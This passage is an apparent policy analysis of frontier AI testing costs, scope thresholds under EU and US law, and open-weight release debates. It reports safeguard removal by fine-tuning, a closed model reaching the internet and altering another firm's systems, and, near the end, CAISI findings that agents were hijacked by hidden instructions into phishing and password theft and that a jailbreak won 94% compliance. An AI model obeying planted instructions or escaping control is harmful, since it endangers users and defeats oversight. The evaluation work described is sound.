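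The engineering probably costs far more. OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its test machines so that a single break-in would not open a path to the internet. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, partly because of the breach and partly because its unreleased Astra model showed signs of critical hacking ability. In mid-August, a significant number of its research jobs had still not moved to the safer systems. The company describes "great cost and delays" but gives no total.

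Someone also has to respond to the alarms. If OpenAI's staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees. A large company that tests constantly needs them permanently. A small developer might need them for only a week or two, but it may not have four suitable people.

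OpenAI told a reporter that it would not pass the monitoring cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. For now, its investors pay. Weaker models may need less containment, but OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A developer that trains a copy of its model in hacking, to see what an attacker could do with the weights, would need to protect the copy at least as well as the original.

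### Less time for outside testers

Some testers told Axios in late July that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and reach its usage limit before finishing a large test. Benchmarks that measure hacking ability accurately are also becoming too expensive to build, because bigger tests use more computing power.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blames the voluntary system for all three problems. He told Axios that because companies choose which testers to admit, "you have to stay on their good side". That makes it hard for a tester to insist on another week.

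More money would solve only part of this. It can buy enough computers to run a thousand attempts in parallel, but people still have to read the suspicious ones. METR could not complete its usual process in five days.

Some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training, when there is more time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after the breach that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. But testing during training means testing many versions. When the nonprofit EleutherAI released 2,464 intermediate versions of its small Pythia models, researchers noted that evaluating them all could cost more than training them. A frontier developer would have to choose a few versions to test and accept some risk between tests.

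### Paperwork and delay

Estimates of legal and documentation costs are poor. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on the European Parliament's draft rules, assumed that compliance for one general-purpose model would take five full-time staff three months. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, the total is $375,000.

Other published figures are for AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, rather than the models behind them, so they are not estimates of what it costs to test a frontier model. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a maximum of €400,000 for some systems, and another estimate that compliance could account for up to 17% of a system's total cost.

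Some of the work continues after release. Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*. An open-weight developer may find this difficult because it can't see how people use their copies of the model.

Delay can cost more than everything else in testing. It hurts commercial developers most, unlike direct testing costs, which hurt small developers most. If a developer expects to stay ahead of its competitors for six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of its lead. If the new model would have earned an extra $10 million a month, the developer loses about $10 million. A university that gives its model away loses no revenue, but a delay may push the release past the end of a grant or leave the model outdated by the time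 it is published.

### The same bill for large and small developers

The table adds up the costs of an illustrative test programme for one model. It leaves out the costs of new cyber tasks and of engineering a secure environment, as well as any loss from delay.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nine agent benchmarks, eight runs each | $36,000 | One model's share of the leaderboard's bill |
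| 300 long attempts at one cyber task | $15,000 | 50 million tokens each, at an assumed $1 per million |
| Monitoring | $10,000 | 20% of the computing cost above |
| Five compliance staff for three months | $375,000 | Assumed cost of $300,000 a year each |
| One human trial | $1.9 million | The 2025 biology trial |
| Total | About $2.3 million | |

Few of these costs depend on the developer's size. Testing a small company's model takes as many attempts and trial participants as testing a large company's model equally reliably. A hypothetical $2 million testing programme would take up 0.4% of a $500 million budget, 4% of a $50 million budget and 40% of a $5 million budget. The largest developer could treat it as a minor expense, but the smallest might have to lay off researchers or train a smaller model.

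The human trial makes up four-fifths of the total cost. Without it, the programme would cost about $436,000, or 9% of the $5 million budget. A small developer's testing costs therefore depend far more on whether it needs its own trial than on how many benchmarks it has to run.

However, the 40% figure assumes a developer with $5 million, and there may be none that small at the frontier. Hugging Face's article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, which such a developer could not afford. It would face the full cost of testing only if the rules also covered weaker models or models it had adapted from someone else's.

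### What publishing the weights adds

An open-weight developer has to pay for worst-case tests as well. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. Spending that much to imitate such an attacker would add more than 40% to the illustrative bill.

An open-weight developer has fewer ways to recover what it spends on testing. A closed developer with 10 million paying users could recover $2 million by charging each of them 20 cents. Some open-weight developers sell access to their models too, but other companies can host the same weights and charge less because they didn't pay for the training or the tests. A developer that only publishes weights earns nothing from the people who download them.

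Modified versions make it unclear who should pay for testing. If 100 groups each adapted a model and had to repeat the $36,000 set of benchmarks, they would spend $3.6 million in total, more than the testing programme for the original. If none of them ran tests, a dangerous change could go unnoticed. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in 2023 that the cost of testing and the responsibility "downstream" would both involve trade-offs.

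At the same hearing, Adriano Koshiyama gave an example from facial recognition. Researchers had repeatedly found bias in software that anyone could download, but nobody had fixed it and people kept using it. One of his clients, a large IT company, used this to argue for closed software, because a company that sells a product can pay for outside tests and accept liability. The client had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it was right that often nobody is obliged to maintain software that is free to download.

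Universities and volunteers also tend to lack the staff that testing requires. The Swiss team behind Apertus had help from public laboratories and a security company, but a group of volunteers may not have contacts at either. Testing can also be expensive. Hugging Face notes that a single run of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget (the most expensive run cost $2,829).

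Publishing a model's weights saves the developer some money because outside laboratories can test the model at their own expense, as several did with GLM-5.2. They can usually do so only after the model's release.

### Does testing shut out open developers?

For large companies that publish weights, such as Meta, Alibaba, Amazon and OpenAI, the cost of testing is a weak reason not to publish. The illustrative programme with a $1 million worst-case study costs about $3.3 million, or 3% to 7% of a training run costing $50 million to $100 million. OpenAI carried out such a study on gpt-oss and still published the model.

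Older estimates of training costs are in the same range. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training a model just large enough for the EU's strictest duties at tens of millions of euros. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives $41 million for GPT-4 and quotes a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that frontier models in 2024 would cost about $1 billion each. Tests costing $3 million would add only 0.3% to a $1 billion training bill. That percentage somewhat understates the burden, because a company that has just spent its money on training may not have another $3 million.

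The arithmetic supports the critics in the case of groups that adapt existing models. For a university that spends $50,000 adapting a model, even the programme without a human trial would cost almost nine times as much as the project. Small developers that train their own models fall in between. Reflection and the Swiss consortium both arranged outside tests and published their models, but a group that gave up because of the cost would have had no model to publish and probably wouldn't have announced its decision.

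The best-documented cases of developers holding models back concern danger rather than the cost of testing. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking ability, and DeepSeek's new policy could keep its strongest models closed for similar reasons. The claim that testing costs drive open developers away still rests on predictions, such as Draief's warning in 2023 that only a few might be able to afford the tests. Government rules have produced little evidence on this claim, because Britain has no compulsory tests and the American framework exempts open models.

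There is better evidence that rising costs shut out testers. OpenAI created a cheaper version of PaperBench because many groups could not afford the full one, and METR has not measured some major models because it lacks the capacity. Hugging Face's article warns that a lack of money now limits academics, journalists and government institutes before a lack of technical skill does. If outside testers drop out, small open-weight developers lose people who might have tested their models for free, while large companies can still pay their own staff to run tests.

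A regulator that introduces compulsory tests could check the prediction about developers while testing is under way. It could ask each developer for an itemised list of its testing costs and record which developers applied for a test but never finished it. It could also watch for open models that cluster just below the size at which testing becomes compulsory, and ask their developers whether they would have trained something larger without the rule.

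## Deciding which models and developers must be tested

Compulsory testing needs a scope threshold, the line above which a model or developer is subject to testing. A line set too low could leave a university group with a testing bill larger than its whole project, while one set too high may allow a model that can break into computer networks to go online untested. The Lords committee suggested a mix of criteria because no single criterion predicts danger perfectly. Legislators in Europe and the United States have since had to choose specific numbers.

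### What each kind of line catches

| Threshold | Catches | Misses | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Expensive models, before anyone has run them | Cheaper models with the same abilities | Quickly, because training methods improve |
| Measured capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities the testers failed to bring out | Slowly, if someone keeps renewing the tests |
| Revenue | Companies that can afford to test | Dangerous models from companies with few sales | Slowly, apart from inflation |
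| Number of users | Popular services | Dangerous models with few users, and downloaded copies | Quickly, because AI use is growing |
| Openness | Models the developer can't withdraw | Dangerous closed models | Slowly, but people disagree about what counts as open |

Compute is popular with legislators because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For most language models, it is roughly

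operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

counting only the parameters the model uses for each token. DeepSeek reported 37 billion such parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for the original GPT-4 of 2023. The EU's line of 10²⁵ would therefore catch GPT-4 and miss DeepSeek V3, although V3 was the stronger model.

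This problem gets worse with time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 10²⁵ two years later. The legal research group LawAI warned a Californian policy working group that an outdated compute threshold can cover large models that have proved manageable while missing small ones that have become dangerous. LawAI listed distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and longer reasoning at the time of use among the causes.

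A capability threshold avoids these errors but requires an initial test to decide which developers need full testing. A short screening test would make this affordable. A regulator could set a low compute threshold for screening and require the full set of tests only from developers whose models score well on it. The score that triggers full testing would need to be low enough to leave a wide margin for error, because a model that falls just below it may never be tested more thoroughly.

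Revenue is a better measure of a developer's ability to pay for testing than of the danger it poses. Counting users works especially badly for open-weight models. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it, but people who download a model don't have to register with its developer. A model with few users can also still be misused, since that takes only one person.

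### The European rules

The European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the strictest category, models with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in this category based on other evidence, such as benchmark results.

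The developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, so changing it doesn't take a new law.

Developers of open models below 10²⁵ operations are exempt from providing technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that allows anyone to use, change and share the model. The exemption ends at the systemic-risk threshold, according to Article 53 in *AI Act Documents*. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that exempt developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All exempt developers still need a copyright policy and a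 public summary of their training data, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*.

So the exemption reduces paperwork for open-weight developers but doesn't change whether they must run safety tests. No developer has to run the systemic-risk tests on a model below the threshold, and every developer has to run them on a model above it, even if the weights are published.

Someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, their duties mainly cover the modification. This protects thousands of small projects, but the amount of training is a poor guide to how much a change matters. Training DeepSeek V3 on another billion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 1/5,000 of the threshold. OpenAI needed only modest extra training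 to make gpt-oss stop refusing. The European rule therefore leaves out nearly all the modifications that make a model dangerous, and relies on the original developer to anticipate them.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, and €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's sales, for one with a turnover of €20 million. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, though this has little effect once the weights have been openly released.

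### The state laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Anthropic called this an acceptable starting point when it endorsed the bill, but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. The main duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company supported this exemption to protect start-ups. A smaller developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must still publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

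SB 53 also requires the larger developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law has no exemption for open models, and publishing weights counts as deployment. But it sets no pass mark, so a developer can comply by describing its own tests and release rules, even if they are weak.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline is tight for an open-weight developer, which may first learn of an incident from the news. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

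Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own safety policies. A developer that never promised to test modified copies of its model could therefore pass the audit without testing any. An annual audit may also come months after a developer has published a model's weights.

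CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws place duties only on model developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply computing power. Leaving these companies out keeps the laws simple but gives the states little power over a model whose developer is abroad.

### Three developers under the same laws

Suppose a firm with €50 billion in revenue publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A start-up with €20 million in revenue publishes one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than DeepSeek V3 was. A university then trains the start-up's model on another billion tokens and publishes the result.

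| | Large firm | Start-up | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Full systemic-risk duties, including tests | Copyright policy and training summary, if its licence qualifies | No provider duties |
| California | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports | None | None |
| New York, from 2027 | Registration, framework, incident reports | None | None |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Framework and incident reports; audits from 2028 | None | None |
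| Compulsory safety test | In the EU | None | None |

The large firm can't avoid any of these duties by publishing the weights. It can publish without anyone's permission if it has done what the laws require and the Commission does not intervene.

The start-up has few duties now, but that could change suddenly. If its next model takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as the last, it will have to meet the full set of European duties. Later training also counts towards the threshold, so a model built with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could pass it during an update. A licence clause that bars large companies from using the model free of charge would probably end the start-up's exemption.

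The start-up would have to use 25 times as much compute before any US state law applied to it. Until then, it could publish a model capable of serious cyber attacks without testing it, because no American threshold depends on what a model can do.

None of these laws would require the university to test its model, and its work may also qualify for the EU's research exemption, which *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) describes. In California, the university is exempt because it falls below the compute threshold. Its revenue might not exempt it, since a large university may well have more than $500 million and SB 53 counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. Exempting the university is reasonable if it has adapted the model to read medieval manuscripts, but much less so if it has trained the model to find software flaws. A narrow duty on anyone who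 deliberately trains a model for a listed dangerous task and publishes it would cover the second case without burdening most developers who modify models.

### The case for sparing open models

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that safety rules tend to favour closed models even when they apply to everyone. A closed developer can comply with a licence or export control because it decides who uses its model. An open developer gives up that control, so a rule that makes it liable for other people's modifications exposes it to a risk it can't limit. Exempting models below a compute threshold only postpones the problem. Once an open model passes the threshold, its developer faces what the article calls a regulatory cliff, with uncertain liability and guidance drawn mostly from the practices of closed companies.

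The case for openness rests on competition and research. If the best open models always trail the frontier, companies and public agencies will have to rent their most capable AI from a few firms, without being able to inspect or adapt it. By August 2025 developers had shared over 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026)). Open models also matter to governments that want their own AI capability. France, for example, sees Mistral's models as a way to depend less on foreign suppliers.

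AI Frontiers also calls for a minimum standard of evidence for restrictions, and argued in 2025 that the best models gave criminals only negligible help. That claim is now much less convincing for hacking, given what Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do. It holds up better for biology, where the 2025 trial with beginners found no significant overall benefit.

The article would, however, accept a requirement for frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision to publish. It objects instead to licences, bans and open-ended liability.

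### The case against an exemption

The White House left open models out of its voluntary review. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objected that publishing weights is a business choice that doesn't reduce a model's risks. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no reason for that plan to excuse the newer model from tests that the older one needed.

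Supporters of an exemption reply that users can strip out an open model's safeguards in minutes, so testing them is pointless. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models by distilling or fine-tuning them. That is true, but it understates the difference, because the developer of a closed model can detect and block such attempts. A better answer is that removable safeguards make capability tests more important.

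Another reply is that a ban can't work once the weights are public, since only law-abiding companies would obey it. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He adds that people mostly get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented cloud servers, all of which the US government can regulate. The comparison with guns is weak because copying a file is free and leaves the original in place. His point about servers is stronger for the largest models, which need hardware that few criminals own, than for models that run on a laptop.

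The two sides disagree less about testing than about what should follow a bad result. AI Frontiers would generally let a developer publish unless the risk were unacceptable and no less burdensome remedy existed, while MacCarthy would ban a model that failed. A regulator could require the test now and leave the power to block a release for a separate decision that requires stronger evidence. Without that power, though, a test that found a clear danger would produce only a warning.

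### Anthropic's proposals of July 2026

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting the ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied on 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He wrote on behalf of Anthropic that it had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or foreign armies from using them.

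He also asked for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber attacks, biology and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

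Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but he did not agree that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he feared the opposite, because a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute. He wanted to settle such questions by testing, which can show what information about viruses a model can provide, but not how well hospitals and governments would cope with an outbreak.

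The charge of self-interest is understandable, because closed-model companies benefit from scrutiny of open ones, and the chip and distillation measures would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Axios reported in its article on OpenAI and Anthropic that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who said scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls a capability threshold with an exemption for small developers the right structure, but adds that AI companies should not set the threshold alone.

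Whether a developer is exempt depends on how the threshold is written. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a rich company that gives its models away, which California's revenue test might not. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

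These limits would exempt small competitors, which is inconsistent with the charge that Anthropic wants to burden them with paperwork. The limits also conflict with Amodei's call a month later to test every sufficiently capable model. A small company with a very dangerous model would have no obligations, and DeepSeek V3 would have been exempt on compute alone. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem and suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, but one already makes sense because open models trail the frontier so little in hacking.

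### The bill that leaked in October

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes when it would let the government block a model:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
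- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, and no other agency may suspend a model.

These conditions are especially hard to meet for open weights. The harm may come months after release, from a copy someone has modified, so the government would struggle to show that harm is imminent. If it waited until harm was imminent, the copies would already be beyond its control. Under a test designed for open models, the government would assess how likely serious harm is over the whole time the copies remain useful.

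Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July that sets duties according to the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Both would require outside evaluations. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complains that Anthropic's version has no licences or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm of blocking it to the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of allowing the release.

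Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also stop the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If states can't act and the department can't update the rules, only Congress can respond when a threshold goes out of date. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws without a rigorous federal regime and suggested exploring licences for evaluators.

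Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security at AI companies and on models that escape their developers' control. A court hearing would also protect an unpopular developer from an official's arbitrary decision, which is a reasonable concern after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. That protection could matter just as much to a small open-weight company that can't afford a long dispute with the government.

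Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He called the draft a translation of the June framework that left out some things the company would like to see in law, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The draft is better evidence of self-interest than the July post because it is weaker than Anthropic's published proposals where the government would gain power over the company. But earlier in the summer, Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months, while OpenAI backed a version without them.

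### Steps instead of a cliff

A single line forces a choice between full openness and none. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose several levels of access, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safer:

| Evidence about the model | Access |
|---|---|
| Low risk | Anyone can download the weights |
| Above a danger threshold, but valuable to science | Only approved researchers can download the weights |
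| Too risky for downloads | Researchers work with the model in a closed environment and never receive the weights |
| Beyond any safe level of openness | No open access |

The system for approved researchers resembles the UK Biobank's system for medical data, in which applicants prove who they are and agree to security rules. It would give a university most of what it needs from a powerful model. But a leak of medical data harms the people in the database, while one leaked copy of the weights ends the restriction on the model for everyone. A leak becomes more likely as a developer approves more researchers. If each of 200 approved groups had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

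Özcan and colleagues leave the thresholds for government institutes to develop with specialists in fields such as biological weapons. They acknowledge that running a restricted-access system takes money and staff, and that it could leave most of the world without the most capable models.

Rules can change developers' decisions about openness in ways that legislators don't intend. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general model and a second company that adapts it. The developer chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it falls short of the regulator's definition of open, θ, it pays a penalty, p. It prefers meeting the definition to staying closed only if

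p ≥ θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after adaptation, and revenue equals α₁. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue from a closed model, or a gain in reputation ε from an open one. Running the model costs c per unit of performance.

If α₀ = α₁ = 1, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, c = 0.05 and θ = 0.6, the penalty must be at least 0.81 to persuade a developer to open its model. For a model that performs five times as well, the penalty must be at least 4.05. With a penalty of 1, the developer of the weaker model would therefore open it, while the developer of the stronger one would pay and stay closed. If the penalty and the definition are both too demanding, the developer may not release the model at all.

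Exempting open-weight models from safety tests works like this penalty, because a developer can avoid the cost of testing by publishing its weights. A bill of about $2 million would not persuade a company with billions in revenue to give away its best model, but it might persuade a small one. Worse, a developer that expected its closed model to fail a test could publish the weights instead. If open and closed models faced the same tests at the same cost, p would be zero and testing would not affect the choice between open and closed release. But worst-case studies of open models make openness more expensive, which is a reason to share the cost of the studies, not to skip them. Qiu and colleagues treat openness as generally beneficial and leave safety risks out of their model, so it can show how developers might respond to an exemption but not whether one is wise.

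### Developers in other countries

Because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, a national rule may not cover them. A testing requirement for only American or European companies would apply to Amazon, Reflection and Mistral but not to Moonshot or Z.ai. Users could then switch to an untested Chinese model, and the domestic developers would have paid for tests without making anyone much safer.

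The EU AI Act avoids this in principle, because it applies to anyone who places a model on the European market. A Chinese developer of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it and appoint a representative in the EU. But the Commission has little to fine if the developer has no offices or sales in Europe. If the developer's licence excludes Europe, people there can still download the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds the excluded model into its own product can become responsible for the model as its provider, which may leave a small business with duties that the original developer avoided.

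The American state laws reach foreign developers even less well. A Chinese laboratory could fall below the revenue or compute threshold, and a state attorney general would have trouble collecting a fine from it. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios noted at the time that there were no detailed federal safety standards for American models.

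A national regulator could still require large hosting sites and cloud providers to wait for a test result before offering a foreign model above the capability threshold. This would affect ordinary users more than determined attackers, but it would give foreign developers a commercial reason to cooperate. MacCarthy would go further and make safety tests a condition of access to the whole American market. If a developer refuses, the regulator can download the weights and run the tests itself, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but only after the weights are published.

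Testing before publication needs the cooperation of the developer's government. Amodei and MacCarthy both conclude that China would have to take part. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy points out that US and Chinese police already work together against child abuse networks and online scams.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither is an agreement to test models. Chinese developers have taken partial steps on their own, through Z.ai's two-week delay and DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights. A modest first agreement could therefore have each government get its own developers' models tested for a short list of dangers before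 publication. The two governments would exchange results in a common format without sharing weights or test questions still in use.

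## Lowering the cost for small and open developers

A small developer can pay less for testing only if someone else does part of the work or the regulator drops part of it. The regulator therefore has to know which parts it can drop without missing a dangerous model.

### Deciding which tests are worth their price

EU law already requires regulators to keep burdens in proportion to their purpose. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock et al., 2026) turns this principle into a three-step check on whether a regulator should require a particular evaluation. First, the evaluation must be suitable, meaning it provides meaningful information about the risk. The usual next steps in EU law are to ask whether something less burdensome would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for what it achieves. Irregular, a testing company whose chief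 executive co-authored the paper, announced it in *Science Policy Forum Paper*, which counts computing, development effort and disruption to a release among the burdens.

Human trials show how the check could work. Suppose a trial finds that a model gives beginners no significant help in the laboratory, and a newer model scores lower on every biology benchmark. The regulator would probably learn nothing from another $1.9 million trial. If the newer model scores much higher, the old trial provides little evidence about it, and no cheap test can replace a new trial.

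Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) use "proportional" in a different sense in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, which the research organisation RAND published in May. They argue that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights, and they propose "proportional evaluation" approaches for those risks. They also review how developers tested the open-weight models they released between January 2025 and April 2026. Of 37 model families, only one met all four approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

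For most open-weight developers, proportional evaluation in RAND's sense would mean more testing than they do now. The survey doesn't show whether they left tests out because of cost. Since some of the largest open-weight developers are rich companies, cheaper tests alone would probably not close the gap. The survey ended before Apertus 1.5 and Beam came out, both of which had outside testing.

### Free software and public computers

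Developers can easily share the software that runs a test. AISI published its own, Inspect, in May 2024 for anyone to use for free. The tester supplies the tasks, the tools and instructions for the model, and a rule for marking the answers. Inspect then runs the test and records each step, and the tester can repeat it on another developer's model with little extra work. A small developer can start with the same software as the US government, since CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with Inspect's built-in agent, which alternates between reasoning and using tools.

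Developers who use free software still have to pay for computing, and a cheap setup can produce a score that is too low. CAISI limited the agent to 1 million tokens on hacking puzzles, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others, while some of AISI's cyber tasks needed at least 10 million. Setups affect ordinary benchmarks too. CAISI measured GPT-5 at 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI had reported 74.9%. CAISI says its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. A regulator that recommends shared software should therefore also set a minimum budget.

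Worst-case testing of open-weight models also requires tools for modifying the models. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide shared software for this, which they tried on 21 open-weight models. A small developer could use it to run known attacks without having to program them all. The developer would still need someone who could tell whether a weak result meant the model was safe or the attack had gone wrong.

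Public supercomputers, like the ones Switzerland used to train its national model, could reduce developers' computing costs. This would save little on an ordinary test programme, because computing accounts for only $61,000 of the illustrative $2.3 million bill. But if the programme included a worst-case study with a $1 million computing budget, free computing could cover nearly a third of the total.

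Universities often have to apply for supercomputer time months in advance, which is too slow for testing a model that may be outdated by then. Training a copy of a model to attack networks is also risky on a shared machine. A government could reserve an isolated part of a supercomputer for safety tests and grant time on it within weeks.

### Tests that governments run

When a government runs the tests itself, the developer may pay nothing. The US centre has done this with several Chinese open-weight models:

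| Model | Main finding on capability | Published |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | The best US model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | 30 September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agent tasks | 12 December 2025, 36 days after release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best US models | 1 May 2026 |
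| GLM-5.2 | Similar to a US model from December 2025 overall, and to one from February 2026 in hacking | 17 July 2026, 31 days after release |
| Kimi K3, with AISI | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, but well behind the best US models | 23 July 2026, four days before the weights were due |

CAISI tested V4 Pro without needing DeepSeek's help. It ran the weights on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own benchmark scores to check for mistakes. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were private. V4 Pro looked level with US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

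CAISI also tests whether outsiders can take control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. In the 2025 evaluation, it found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using leading US models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated environment. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

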